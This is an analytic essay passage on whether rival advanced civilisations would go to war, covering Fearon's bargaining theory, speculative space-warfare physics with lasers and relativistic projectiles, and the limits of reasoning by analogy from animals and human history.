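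On this explanation, people are safer mainly because most of those they might have fought now live under the same government. Two civilisations that have just met don't share a government, so the main cause of the decline would be missing. Some evidence also supports Wright's view that war helped to create large societies. In 2020 Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues reported that, over 3,000 years of Afro-Eurasian history, large states appeared more often where farming was older and warfare was more intense. They estimated the intensity of warfare from distance to the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted raiders, so the finding depends on how well that distance tracks actual warfare.

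Turchin also holds that wars between culturally different peoples are much more likely to end in atrocity. Most people are reluctant to kill other people, so those who want a massacre first persuade their followers that the victims aren't human. With aliens, no such persuasion would be needed. His model for a first meeting with aliens is the European conquest of the Americas. Disease devastated the inhabitants, and the conquerors enslaved or exterminated some peoples and absorbed most of the rest into their own languages and religion.

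Aliens with high moral standards might be dangerous too. Turchin imagines visitors who consider all life sacred but are appalled by how people run the Earth. They might impose a severe redistribution of income, or suddenly reduce the human population to 500 million.

The comparison with the Americas has weaknesses. Germs did much of the damage, and they could spread because Europeans and Native Americans were the same species. Microbes that evolved on another planet might be unable to infect anyone. The conquerors also wanted land, gold and labour, which a civilisation able to travel between stars could probably get more easily elsewhere. A reader of Turchin's essay doubted that people have anything aliens would want, and Turchin answered that the Earth is prime real estate. The reader replied that for every habitable planet with a technological species there are probably a hundred without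 one, and that settlers would avoid the occupied planet as people avoid a scorpion's nest. Neither Turchin nor the reader has evidence about what aliens want, but the conquest does show that a society able to cross an ocean may still plunder.

### Why modern freedom from competition may be temporary

People in rich countries do many things that don't help them or their societies compete. They have few children, retire while they can still work, and ban technologies they dislike. Assadi accepts that deliberate choices have shaped the last few centuries and mentions constitutions and religions that have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. He gives two reasons why this freedom to choose may not last.

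One possibility is that incomes will fall back to subsistence. They are high now because the economy has grown faster than the population, but economic growth can't continue forever. The laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to do most tasks, and improvements must get smaller as people approach it. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If output stopped growing when people earned thirty times what they needed to survive, and the population kept growing by just 0.1% a year, incomes would reach subsistence after about 3,400 years.

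Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people can hold beliefs and habits that would once have ruined them. A fisherman near starvation could starve if he is wrong about where the fish are. Even the strange customs of people in his position may be useful. In the interview, Assadi repeats a claim that hunters in Canada chose where to look for caribou by reading bones, which made their movements random and kept the herds from learning to avoid them.

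This reasoning is weakest on population, because birth rates have fallen in most of the world and a population that isn't growing won't drive incomes down. One answer, like Bostrom's point about the Hutterites, is that groups such as the Amish will eventually make up most of humanity. This requires their families to remain large and enough of their children to stay. If each couple has six children and a share *k* of them keep the group's way of life, the group multiplies by 3*k* each generation, so it shrinks if more than two-thirds leave. Assadi recommends a paper in which Kevin Kuruc and colleagues argue that passing fertility from parents to children isn't enough to guarantee long-term growth, and he considers the question open. He is less doubtful about digital minds, for much the same reasons as Bostrom.

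Assadi's other reason is that rapid invention keeps interrupting selection, as it may have with nuclear power. He cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if each war differs greatly from the one before. Farming stayed advantageous for thousands of years, long enough to displace foraging almost everywhere, but industrial technology is only about ten generations old and has changed throughout. A custom that began then with 0.1% of the population and had an advantage of 1% per generation would by now have reached 0.11%. It would need some 17,000 years to reach half, and might do so if technology stopped changing.

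This explains why competition could look weak now even if it will be decisive later, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because a world where selection has stopped for good would look the same today as one where it will resume once technology settles.

Competitive pressure could return without bringing back war. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that prosperity gives people more to steal but also makes each extra dollar matter less to them, and that the second effect is stronger. Poverty would reverse both effects, so on Garfinkel's view a civilisation at subsistence might be more tempted to fight. This argument assumes minds that become satisfied as they grow richer, which is true of humans but may not be true of other minds.

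### From one species to others

How far these patterns apply to other civilisations depends partly on how often each has occurred. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and farmers displaced foragers across much of Africa and Southeast Asia as well as Europe, so replacement that nobody chose is a recurring pattern. The Long Peace has happened once, among a handful of great powers that were the first to possess nuclear weapons. Hundreds of peoples lost to European conquest, but there were only a few conquerors, all from one continent and within a few centuries. All the cases also come from one species on one planet, where even strangers could catch the same diseases, eat the same crops and have children together.

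The fall in European homicide is the best evidence here about inherited motives. Twenty-five generations are too few for natural selection to have made Europeans ten times less inclined to kill, so courts, police, customs and wealth must have caused most of the fall. The people who committed the massacres at El Fasher had much the same biology as people who live in cities with hardly any murders. An evolved aggressive temperament therefore doesn't determine how much killing a society will have, even if nobody redesigns minds. A forecaster would need to know about a species' institutions, and whether they extend to strangers, as well as its instincts.

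Assadi acknowledges that his historical case is limited because, for most of history, nobody had the technology to govern the whole world. The fact that humanity didn't choose its past is therefore weak evidence that it can't choose its future. Foragers in Spain couldn't reach an agreement with foragers in Poland, or learn what farming would do to their descendants. Governments today can at least negotiate with every other government, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

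## Whether rivals with advanced technology would fight

Rivals who can negotiate don't have to fight, even when they want the same thing. Competition between two civilisations gives them a reason for war only if they can't find or keep a deal that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have worked out why states fail to make such deals, and much of their reasoning doesn't depend on human nature, so it may apply to other kinds of rival.

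### War as failed bargaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree at once on the terms that the war would eventually produce, even if the winner's gains would exceed its losses. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing beforehand.

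Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a group of star systems. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest is better for both than war.

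If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning a war is *p*, and the war would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, then both sides would prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is the total loss from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The deal needn't be fair, since a much stronger civilisation could get most of the prize without fighting.

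Fearon concludes that the absence of a common government doesn't explain war. Without one, nobody will stop states from fighting, but that doesn't mean they would rather fight than bargain. He makes the same objection to the security dilemma. Torres's case for war among scattered colonies relies on both ideas, so it also needs a reason why the colonies couldn't make deals.

The model assumes that both sides count fighting as a loss. If A hated B so much that it counted the fighting as a gain of 15, war would be worth 75 to A and 30 to B, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Fearon also sets aside rulers who start wars that benefit themselves but harm their subjects.

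He also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Two princes can't share a throne, though they could take turns or toss a coin for it. Powell (2006) argues that the real problem in such cases is whether the sides would keep their agreement, since the loser of the toss might fight anyway. There are many star systems, so rivals should find them easier to divide than a throne.

### Secrets and bluffs

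Suppose B has secretly built a weapon that reduces A's chance of winning to 30%. A still believes its chance is 60%, so it will accept no less than 50. B expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will accept no less than 60. Together they want 110, but the prize is 100. This happens because their estimates of their own chances add up to 130%, and the excess over 100% is worth 30, which is more than the combined costs of 20.

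B could tell A about the weapon, but A might then find a countermeasure. A might also think B was bluffing, because a weaker B would make the same claim to get a better deal. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better information about both armies, gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't just tell the Russians how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe it.

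Rivals can also agree about their strength and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A knows that it has a 60% chance of winning but doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. B would let A have up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is 30, and expects to get 50 on average from a war, a demand for 90 brings it 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average. A demand for 70, which B would accept in either case, brings 70. A rational A will therefore demand 90 and accept a 30% risk of war.

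B gains nothing by announcing that it will fight, because it would say so even if it were bluffing. To be convincing, it must do something it would avoid if it were less determined, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can themselves bring war closer. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster and took little notice.

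### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even rivals with no secrets from each other may face a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind itself to keep an agreement once its position changes. The clearest case is an expected shift in power.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute a territory that will yield 100 a century for ten centuries. A war now would settle who gets all 1,000. A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 100 in the fighting, so the war is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. But A is growing, and after the first century its chance of winning will be 90%. A war over the remaining 900 would then be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to B, so B would have to give up all of it without a fight. B can therefore get at most the first century's 100 from peace, and it does better by attacking now.

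Both would prefer a deal in which A pays B 350 over the ten centuries. A would keep 650, more than the 500 it can expect from war. But at least 250 of the payment would fall due after A had become stronger, when it would have no reason to pay. Fearon argues that this inability to make a binding promise, rather than the growth of a rival as such, causes preventive war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his account to a state close to building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that rivals who expect to become helpless might attack first, and considers the risk significant. Assadi points out that a deal can itself shift power. If a country receives 60% of some disputed resources because it had a 60% chance of winning a war, those resources make it stronger, and it can then make new demands.

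An advantage to whoever strikes first can also make a deal impossible. Suppose that a surprise attack adds 15 points to the attacker's chance of winning, so A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and B wins 55% of the time if it does. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B, which again adds up to 110. A's chance of winning falls from 75% to 45% if B strikes first instead, and that 30-point difference is larger than the combined costs of 20. Hobbes's "anticipation" is therefore rational here. Whether striking first would give advanced civilisations such a large advantage depends on their weapons.

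### Whether technology would make agreement easier

Assadi gives several reasons to think that advanced technology would make war between rivals less likely. He suggests that the German, Russian and Austrian governments might have held back in 1914 if they had foreseen a total war instead of a limited one. AI advisers might foresee such consequences and handle more complicated negotiations than people can.

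Cryptography might help when rivals keep their military strength secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without giving away information that would help an enemy destroy them, and Assadi suggests that such a proof might solve the problem. If B could prove that its secret weapon cut A's chance of winning to 30%, the two could settle on any share for A between 20 and 40. But these proofs apply only to data. A proof could show that a secret list contains a hundred submarines, but not that the submarines exist, so somebody would still have to inspect them or trust a sensor.

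Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show how determined they were. Digital minds might go further and open their thoughts to inspection.

For commitment problems, Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Peace treaties could work the same way. In the example of the ten centuries, A would have to deposit more than the 250 it could later gain by defaulting. Whoever held the deposit would also have to be safe from A after A had grown, which is hard to arrange if A will be the strongest power.

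Another idea, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman, is the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement. This could suit civilisations light-years apart, because a robot on site could act without waiting for orders. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

The Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent to expert readers but have hidden malicious functions, shows how hard that might be. In 2015 the task was to cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection, in which software compares an object with a real warhead and reports only "yes" or "no". The winning program could be made to report "yes" for an object with very little nuclear material in it. A country using it could pretend to dismantle warheads and keep the real ones. Lennart Heim told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a language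 that allows mathematical checks of a program's behaviour, although the two sides could still misunderstand what they had checked.

Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception. Some futurists expect very capable AI systems to cooperate easily, by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they have to keep their promises. Assadi argues that if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. A system would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running, and that it had no copies elsewhere with different intentions.

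Technology can also shift power quickly. Assadi says that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. That country's rivals would be in B's position in the example of the ten centuries. The danger should be greatest while technology is changing fast. Civilisations that had invented nearly everything could still grow at different rates, but sudden leaps would be less likely.

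Rivals might also come to want the same things. Assadi suggests that many disputes about values may rest on disagreements about facts, which better research could settle. But agents built with fixed and opposed goals would have no reason to converge.

### Why the strength of defence matters

The offence-defence balance is how many resources an attacker needs to take or destroy something, compared with how many a defender needs to keep it. If defences raised A's war losses from 10 to 70, war would be worth 60 − 70 = −10 to A, and A wouldn't attack even if B offered it nothing. Secrets and shifts of power would also have to be much larger to rule out every possible deal.

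Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that defenders have a strong advantage in wars between galaxies. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he isn't a physicist, imagines a war between two equally matched civilisations, one holding the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of known physics. Wiblin presented the analysis in a 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours and reached the same conclusion, but he follows Millidge too closely to count as independent support. An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes much of Millidge's physics but accepts that his conclusion is probably right.

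An attacker aiming a laser at a distant target sees the target as it was when the light left it, and the beam takes just as long to arrive, so the target may no longer be where the attacker expects. If the attacker sends a projectile instead, the defender may see it coming. The table shows how far a target would drift from its expected position if it had changed its speed by just one metre per second, and how much warning the defender would have if it saw the launch of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light.

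| Distance | Delay in aiming a laser | Drift at 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between planets (20 light-minutes) | 40 minutes | 2.4 km | 2 minutes |
| To the nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 8.4 years | 265,000 km | 5.6 months |
| To Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 278,000 years |

### Lasers

Millidge imagines collectors around every star in a galaxy, turning starlight into laser beams with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. He puts the energy needed to break up the Earth at about 10³² joules, so the combined beams, focused on the planet, would destroy it in about a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, which doesn't match his figures.) The victim would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beams.

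*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that the beam would spread too much. A laser of wavelength *λ*, fired from a mirror of width *D* over a distance *L*, makes a spot with a radius of about

*r* = 1.22*λL*/*D*.

Focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 km in radius at Andromeda's distance would require a mirror, or a coordinated array of mirrors, about 10¹¹ metres wide, roughly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's mirrors, thousands of kilometres across, are at least ten thousand times too small, while the critique's figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres is at least a thousand times too large.

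This doesn't protect planets. With mirrors only 1,000 km wide, the spot would have a radius of 29 million km. The Earth would intercept a tiny fraction of the power but would still absorb 10³² joules in about six hours.

According to the critique, lasers spread across a galaxy also couldn't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take up to 100,000 years. This delay would prevent the quick changes of target that Millidge describes, but the attackers could still plan a first strike long in advance.

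Millidge argues that a civilisation could defend itself against lasers by moving away from stars. A cautious civilisation would extract hydrogen from its stars and spread out in billions of habitats that change course at random. He says attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog", and that a beam widened to cover more space would only warm the habitats mildly.

The beam could be very wide and still kill. At 10³⁵ watts, a spot 180 billion km in radius would receive a million watts per square metre, about 700 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. An hour of that could melt most of a metre of rock. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second would still be inside the spot. But giving every part of the galaxy's disc one such hour would take about 800 million years. The defence therefore works mainly because the inhabitants are scattered across the whole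 galaxy, and much less because each habitat dodges.

A dispersed civilisation would think more slowly, because minds work faster when their parts are close together. It would have to stay dispersed even in peacetime, since a laser strike gives no time to scatter. Millidge also suggests sheltering behind black holes, but the critique points out that their gravity bends light inwards, so the space behind one could be brighter than its surroundings.

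### Relativistic projectiles

A projectile can steer towards its target as it approaches, which solves the problem of aiming. At 90% of the speed of light it needs no explosive, since each kilogram has as much kinetic energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it off course. Space is so empty that the projectile will probably hit nothing else. The critique doubts that deflection is easy. For a projectile of a billion kilograms, one light-hour away and aimed at a target 100 km across, it calculates that the defender would have to change the projectile's sideways speed by 25 metres per second, which would take about 10²⁰ joules.

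Launching that projectile, however, takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. The critique also gives the defender 4,000 seconds to respond, but light from the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to arrive. The defender's first pulse would reach the projectile with about 210 seconds left, so the push would have to be nearly twenty times as hard. Even then, deflection would take only about one sixty-thousandth of the launch energy.

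Finding the projectiles may be harder than deflecting them. An attacker could keep them cold and dark, surround them with decoys, and split each into thousands of pieces near the end of the journey. Even a one-gram pellet at this speed would carry 28 kilotons of energy, nearly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Gas between the stars would make some of them easier to detect. At a typical density of one atom per cubic centimetre, it would deliver roughly 100 kilowatts to each square metre of a large projectile's front, enough to make it glow red. But the gas between galaxies is about a million times thinner, so a projectile might stay dark for nearly all of its journey. Millidge proposes placing sensors and clouds of dust far outside the galaxy, and thinks the defender would probably find the projectiles.

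### Invasion fleets

An invader must slow down when it arrives. If it brakes with rockets, it has to carry the fuel the whole way. For a ship moving at speed *v* with an exhaust speed of *u*, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

((1 + *v*/*c*)/(1 − *v*/*c*))^(*c*/2*u*).

To brake from 90% of light speed, a ship whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light would need to start braking with about 2.5 million tonnes for every tonne that arrives. To brake from half the speed of light, it would need about 240 tonnes.

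According to the critique, a magnetic sail could avoid most of this by dragging against the thin gas in space. Settlers bound for an empty galaxy would need a similar method too. But the sail would give off radiation, and Millidge expects braking to last thousands of years, so an alert defender would have plenty of time to shoot. The invaders would also arrive with few supplies and face a civilisation that could use all its industry.

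Millidge therefore thinks an invasion could succeed only after a bombardment lasting perhaps millions of years. The attacker's best chance would then be to send small machines that copy themselves. If a few survived and found material the defender wasn't watching, they could build weapons inside the defender's galaxy, where aiming is far easier.

### Shorter distances

Defenders' advantages shrink as rivals get closer. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage between neighbouring stars. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, expects an overwhelming one unless the attacker has far better technology. He argues that defenders would know their own system better, have shorter supply lines and be able to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy their own planets and asteroids rather than surrender them, leaving an invader little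 to plunder. An invader who wanted matter from stars could take it from billions of undefended ones.

These are good reasons not to invade, but a civilisation could still attack from a distance with a laser. If it captured all the light of one Sun-like star, it could deliver a million watts per square metre to a spot 11 million km in radius in the nearest system. Beam spread would hardly matter, since each of the many mirrors would need to be only about five metres wide. A planet couldn't move out of the way, and a habitat would have to change its speed unpredictably by about 40 metres per second to leave the spot.

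Torres's case for war is strongest for populations close enough to attack each other but too far apart to share a government. At this distance, destroying a neighbour may be much easier than conquering it, so greed gives little reason for war, though fear still might. The best protection would be hidden weapons that could retaliate. A laser attack would be hard to disguise because the beam comes from the attacker's direction, whereas a projectile could change course on the way.

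Gwern's *Colder War* lists four conditions that made a nuclear first strike so tempting early in the Cold War: an attacker could strike everywhere at once, each blow was devastating, nobody could stop it, and the victim might not see it coming in time to respond. Powerful lasers could meet all four conditions between planets in the same system. Even a habitat that keeps changing its speed slightly may move only a few kilometres before a laser arrives. Projectiles would probably be slower, because reaching 90% of the speed of light within 20 light-minutes takes an acceleration of about 33,000 times Earth's gravity.

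Large numbers can also help defenders near Earth. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance there towards defence. Losing a few satellites matters little when thousands remain. Such a constellation is a small-scale version of Millidge's fog, but it protects a communications network rather than a planet's population.

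### Destruction without conquest

Torres mentions weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković answers that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Including dark matter would raise this about tenfold. He adds that the attack would last tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the victims time to prepare. Millidge's laser would need about 190 million years to deliver that much energy.

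But an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars. Breaking up a hundred billion planets like the Earth would take about 10⁴³ joules, 60 million times less than Ćirković's figure. Millidge's laser could supply that in about three years of firing, and killing everyone on the planets would take even less energy. Ćirković's figure therefore rules out one way of destroying a galaxy, but doesn't show that a civilisation living on planets would be safe.

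A chain reaction would also avoid the energy limit, because the attacker would supply only the energy to start it. The extreme case is the bubble of destruction that Torres fears a particle accelerator might create. None of the defences Millidge describes, including scattering, would work against it. Ćirković replies that nobody knows whether the universe is in the unstable state this requires. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays had already collided at far higher energies than accelerators could reach, without setting anything off. The bubble would also kill whoever made it, so it could appeal only to attackers who didn't mind dying. Millidge's conclusion assumes that no such weapon is possible.

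His assumption that the two sides are evenly matched matters less. According to the critique, it is circular, since rivals would usually be unequal. A civilisation with a thousand galaxies could overwhelm a civilisation with one, but it might use more resources than it gained. It could also demand tribute, but strong defences would limit how much it could get.

### If defenders have the advantage

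Millidge expects a universe divided among civilisations that rarely attack each other. Once every galaxy had an owner, even an agent that wanted only paperclips would not attack its neighbours, because a war would use up more material than it gained. A civilisation might still attack for other reasons, such as hatred of its neighbour's way of life. Wiblin thinks such an attacker could often get what it wanted with smaller losses by negotiating, and that a war visible across the universe might bring in third parties.

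If whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it, everyone has a reason to hurry. Wiblin suggests that a few million years of settlement might permanently decide who owns what. Rivals racing for territory could waste much of it, as Hanson's colonists might. Millidge also expects short wars where two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. Each side would have a reason to attack early, because it would know that the other's colonies were weak now but would soon be almost impossible to remove.

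The settlers could prevent those wars by agreeing to divide the galaxy before either side was well established. Strong defences would then help to enforce the border, because neither side could gain by crossing it. This would partly solve the commitment problem, but only if both sides survived long enough to build the defences.

Humanity has none of these protections yet. Earth follows a predictable orbit, and Millidge points out that its forests and reefs would have been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years. He takes Earth's survival as some evidence that no hostile civilisation of this kind is nearby, although only survivors could observe this. Wiblin thinks that an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, and that people could place backup settlements on random orbits within that time.

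Strong defences would protect a cruel civilisation just as well as a kind one. If the first settlers of a galaxy filled it with suffering, their neighbours might see the suffering but have no practical way to stop it.

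## What an analogy with nature can prove, and what evidence would replace it

The argument from nature relies on a similarity between living things and civilisations, while the calculations about lasers, projectiles and treaties do not depend on whether animals fight. Philosophers have tried to say when similarity in some respects gives reason to expect similarity in others.

### How philosophers judge analogies

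In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. He pointed out that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have living creatures too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill later dismissed this argument because people knew so little about the planets.

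Mill judged analogies by counting shared properties. If two well-understood things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he put the chance that they share the next one at 0.9. But there is no natural way to count properties, and whoever makes the argument chooses the list. The same method can therefore support an expectation that civilisations will fight, using a list of hunger, territory and rivalry, or that they will be peaceful, using parental care and the sharing of food.

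Some similarities even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument works better for ancient Mars. A difference can also strengthen an argument. A stag that fights risks injury, which gives it a reason to hold back. A civilisation that could destroy its neighbour without risk would lack that reason, so it would be more likely to attack.

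The philosopher Mary Hesse replaced counting similarities with three requirements in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The two things must share observable properties. In the familiar case, those properties must be causally related to the property we want to infer. The third requirement is that nobody has shown that the new case lacks the essential causes. For example, physicists used to compare heat conduction with fluid flow. On Hesse's account, this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike the amount of fluid, can change.

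Hesse's requirements may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with attraction to metal points.

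The philosopher Paul Bartha requires an analogy to start from a clear connection in the familiar case, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a compound chemically similar to morphine, and their tails curved into an S. Only morphine was known to do this, so he guessed the compound might also relieve pain. People have no tails, but that difference doesn't affect how a drug relieves pain. Tests on animals and then on people showed that the compound worked.

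An analogy that passes Bartha's test makes a conclusion worth investigating but doesn't make it probable. Schaumann's drug, for example, still needed trials. In a letter of 1860, Darwin wrote that comparing natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals, along with other known facts, made his theory probable only "in some very slight degree". He said he then tested whether the theory explained a large number of facts. Nobody can yet run a similar test on advanced civilisations.

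### Comparing organisms with civilisations

The argument from nature infers that civilisations will be violent because they, like organisms, may compete for limited resources. Even among animals, competition leads to frequent fighting only under some conditions, as the Hawk–Dove game shows, so the argument has trouble meeting Bartha's test. It therefore works only if civilisations resemble animals that benefit from fighting. The table lists the most important differences between them.

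| | Organisms | Advanced civilisations | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Most produce far more offspring than can survive | May found colonies rarely or never | Weaker if civilisations limit their growth |
| Inheritance | Offspring resemble their parents, with random changes | Colonies may copy their founders' values exactly, or choose new ones | Could be weaker or stronger |
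| Number of rivals | Often thousands or millions | Perhaps only a few | Weaker, because luck matters more than selection |
| Foresight | Most can't predict the results of a long conflict | Can estimate losses, but can also plan a surprise attack | Could be weaker or stronger |
| Agreements | Strangers can signal and respect ownership, but can't make treaties | Can negotiate, but may be unable to enforce the result | Weaker if agreements last |
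| Distance | Rivals usually meet face to face | Rivals may be light-years apart | Weaker at long range, where defence seems strong |

The differences in reproduction, inheritance and number of rivals affect whether selection continues. They matter less if civilisations fight out of fear, which doesn't require selection.

The most serious difference is that civilisations may be able to make agreements. Two civilisations that can keep a bargain would both do better to divide the prize than to fight, so the connection that holds for stags may not hold for them. It may also fail for rivals in separate galaxies because they are so far apart. But if two neighbours could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, neither agreements nor distance would clearly protect them. The analogy therefore gives us a reason to investigate that danger, but very little reason to expect wars between galaxies.

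Comparisons with people are probably more reliable for our own descendants than for aliens. Archaeologists use the art of the present-day San people of southern Africa to interpret both ancient rock paintings by the San's ancestors and rock art in Europe. The San inherited some of their ancestors' culture, but they have no such connection with ancient Europeans. Even the comparison with their ancestors works only if the meaning of the art has stayed the same. Similarly, our descendants could inherit our motives, but only if those motives survive millions of years of change.

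The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can identify good analogies. He thinks a good analogy depends instead on a particular fact (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). For example, Galileo saw points of light on the Moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunlight in the same way, so he inferred that the Moon has mountains. The inference worked because light and shadow behave alike in both places.

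A similar fact for the argument from nature might be that rivals attack whenever attacking gains them more than any agreement they can rely on. But if we knew this was true of all rivals, we could apply it to civilisations directly, and animals would only be illustrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a form of argument Aristotle described, noting that once we have the general rule, we no longer need the example.

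### Which cases to count

A forecaster might try to avoid these problems by finding out how often similar rivals have fought, but it is hard to decide which rivals are similar. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a man who smokes and climbs mountains will die this year may get one figure from men of his age, another from smokers and a third from mountaineers.

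Animals of the same species cause about 0.3% of deaths in the average mammal but about 20% in meerkats. Human precedents vary too. Britain's thirteen American colonies fought a war to become independent, while Canada and Australia became independent without one. A forecaster could cite either example to predict how colonies on Mars will treat the Earth.

Adding conditions makes a group of cases more relevant but smaller. Many animals defend territories, fewer also live in groups, and only one species has built nuclear weapons. No known species has met a civilisation from another star, so the most relevant group is empty. Treating a forecast's probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, because Hájek argues that this interpretation has its own version of it.

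### A sample of one

One case can be enough to predict others if we already know that they behave alike. For example, a chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample of a compound and predict the melting point of the next. Nobody knows that civilisations behave alike, so one case is not enough to predict what others will do.

We can learn little from humanity alone about what share of technological civilisations are warlike. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then counts humanity as one warlike case. The forecaster's average estimate should rise from 50% to 67%, but there is still a 90% probability that the true share lies between 22% and 97%.

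The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the forecaster had begun with an average estimate of 10%, held as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier observations, the case of humanity would raise it only to 18%.

Even these figures concern civilisations at our present stage. Nobody has observed an advanced one, so our sample of those is zero.

### How the existence of observers affects the evidence

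Our one case also isn't a random sample, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet that produced observers. This is why Bostrom thinks life's past progress on Earth may have been luck.

Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, one in which life leads to intelligent observers on 90% of the planets where it begins and one in which it does so on only 0.1%. A visitor who chose a living planet at random and found observers there should strongly prefer the 90% theory, since it made that result 900 times as likely. But the planet's own inhabitants would see a long record of progress whichever theory was true. Bostrom concludes that the record doesn't support the 90% theory, although a more careful study of its details might.

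This conclusion takes the inhabitants' existence for granted. If they may count their existence as evidence, they should reason as the visitor does, because the hopeful theory made it more likely that they would exist. Philosophers disagree about whether they may count it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against a related claim. That claim is that the historical record gives a biased estimate of catastrophic risks, because nobody could be alive to discover a past catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life on Earth.

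If Bostrom is right, a similar effect weakens some pessimistic readings of nature. Suppose that half of all living worlds are fiercely competitive, and that intelligence evolves on 10% of those but only 1% of the gentler ones. About 91% of the worlds with observers would then have a fiercely competitive past. Observers with such a past would be wrong to think it typical of life, since half of all living worlds are gentle, but right to think that most other civilisations had a similar one. So the effect can undermine a claim about life in general without undermining the claim that civilisations inherit aggressive motives.

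We can partly avoid the problem by studying species that aren't our ancestors. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. We would find that evolution had produced intelligence on our own planet however unlikely this was, so they look for other evidence, including similar traits that evolved separately. The same approach could help with violence. Humans would presumably exist whether or not ants fought wars, so ant wars are good evidence that selection can produce organised killing, although they don't show that it usually does.

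### Assadi's alternative

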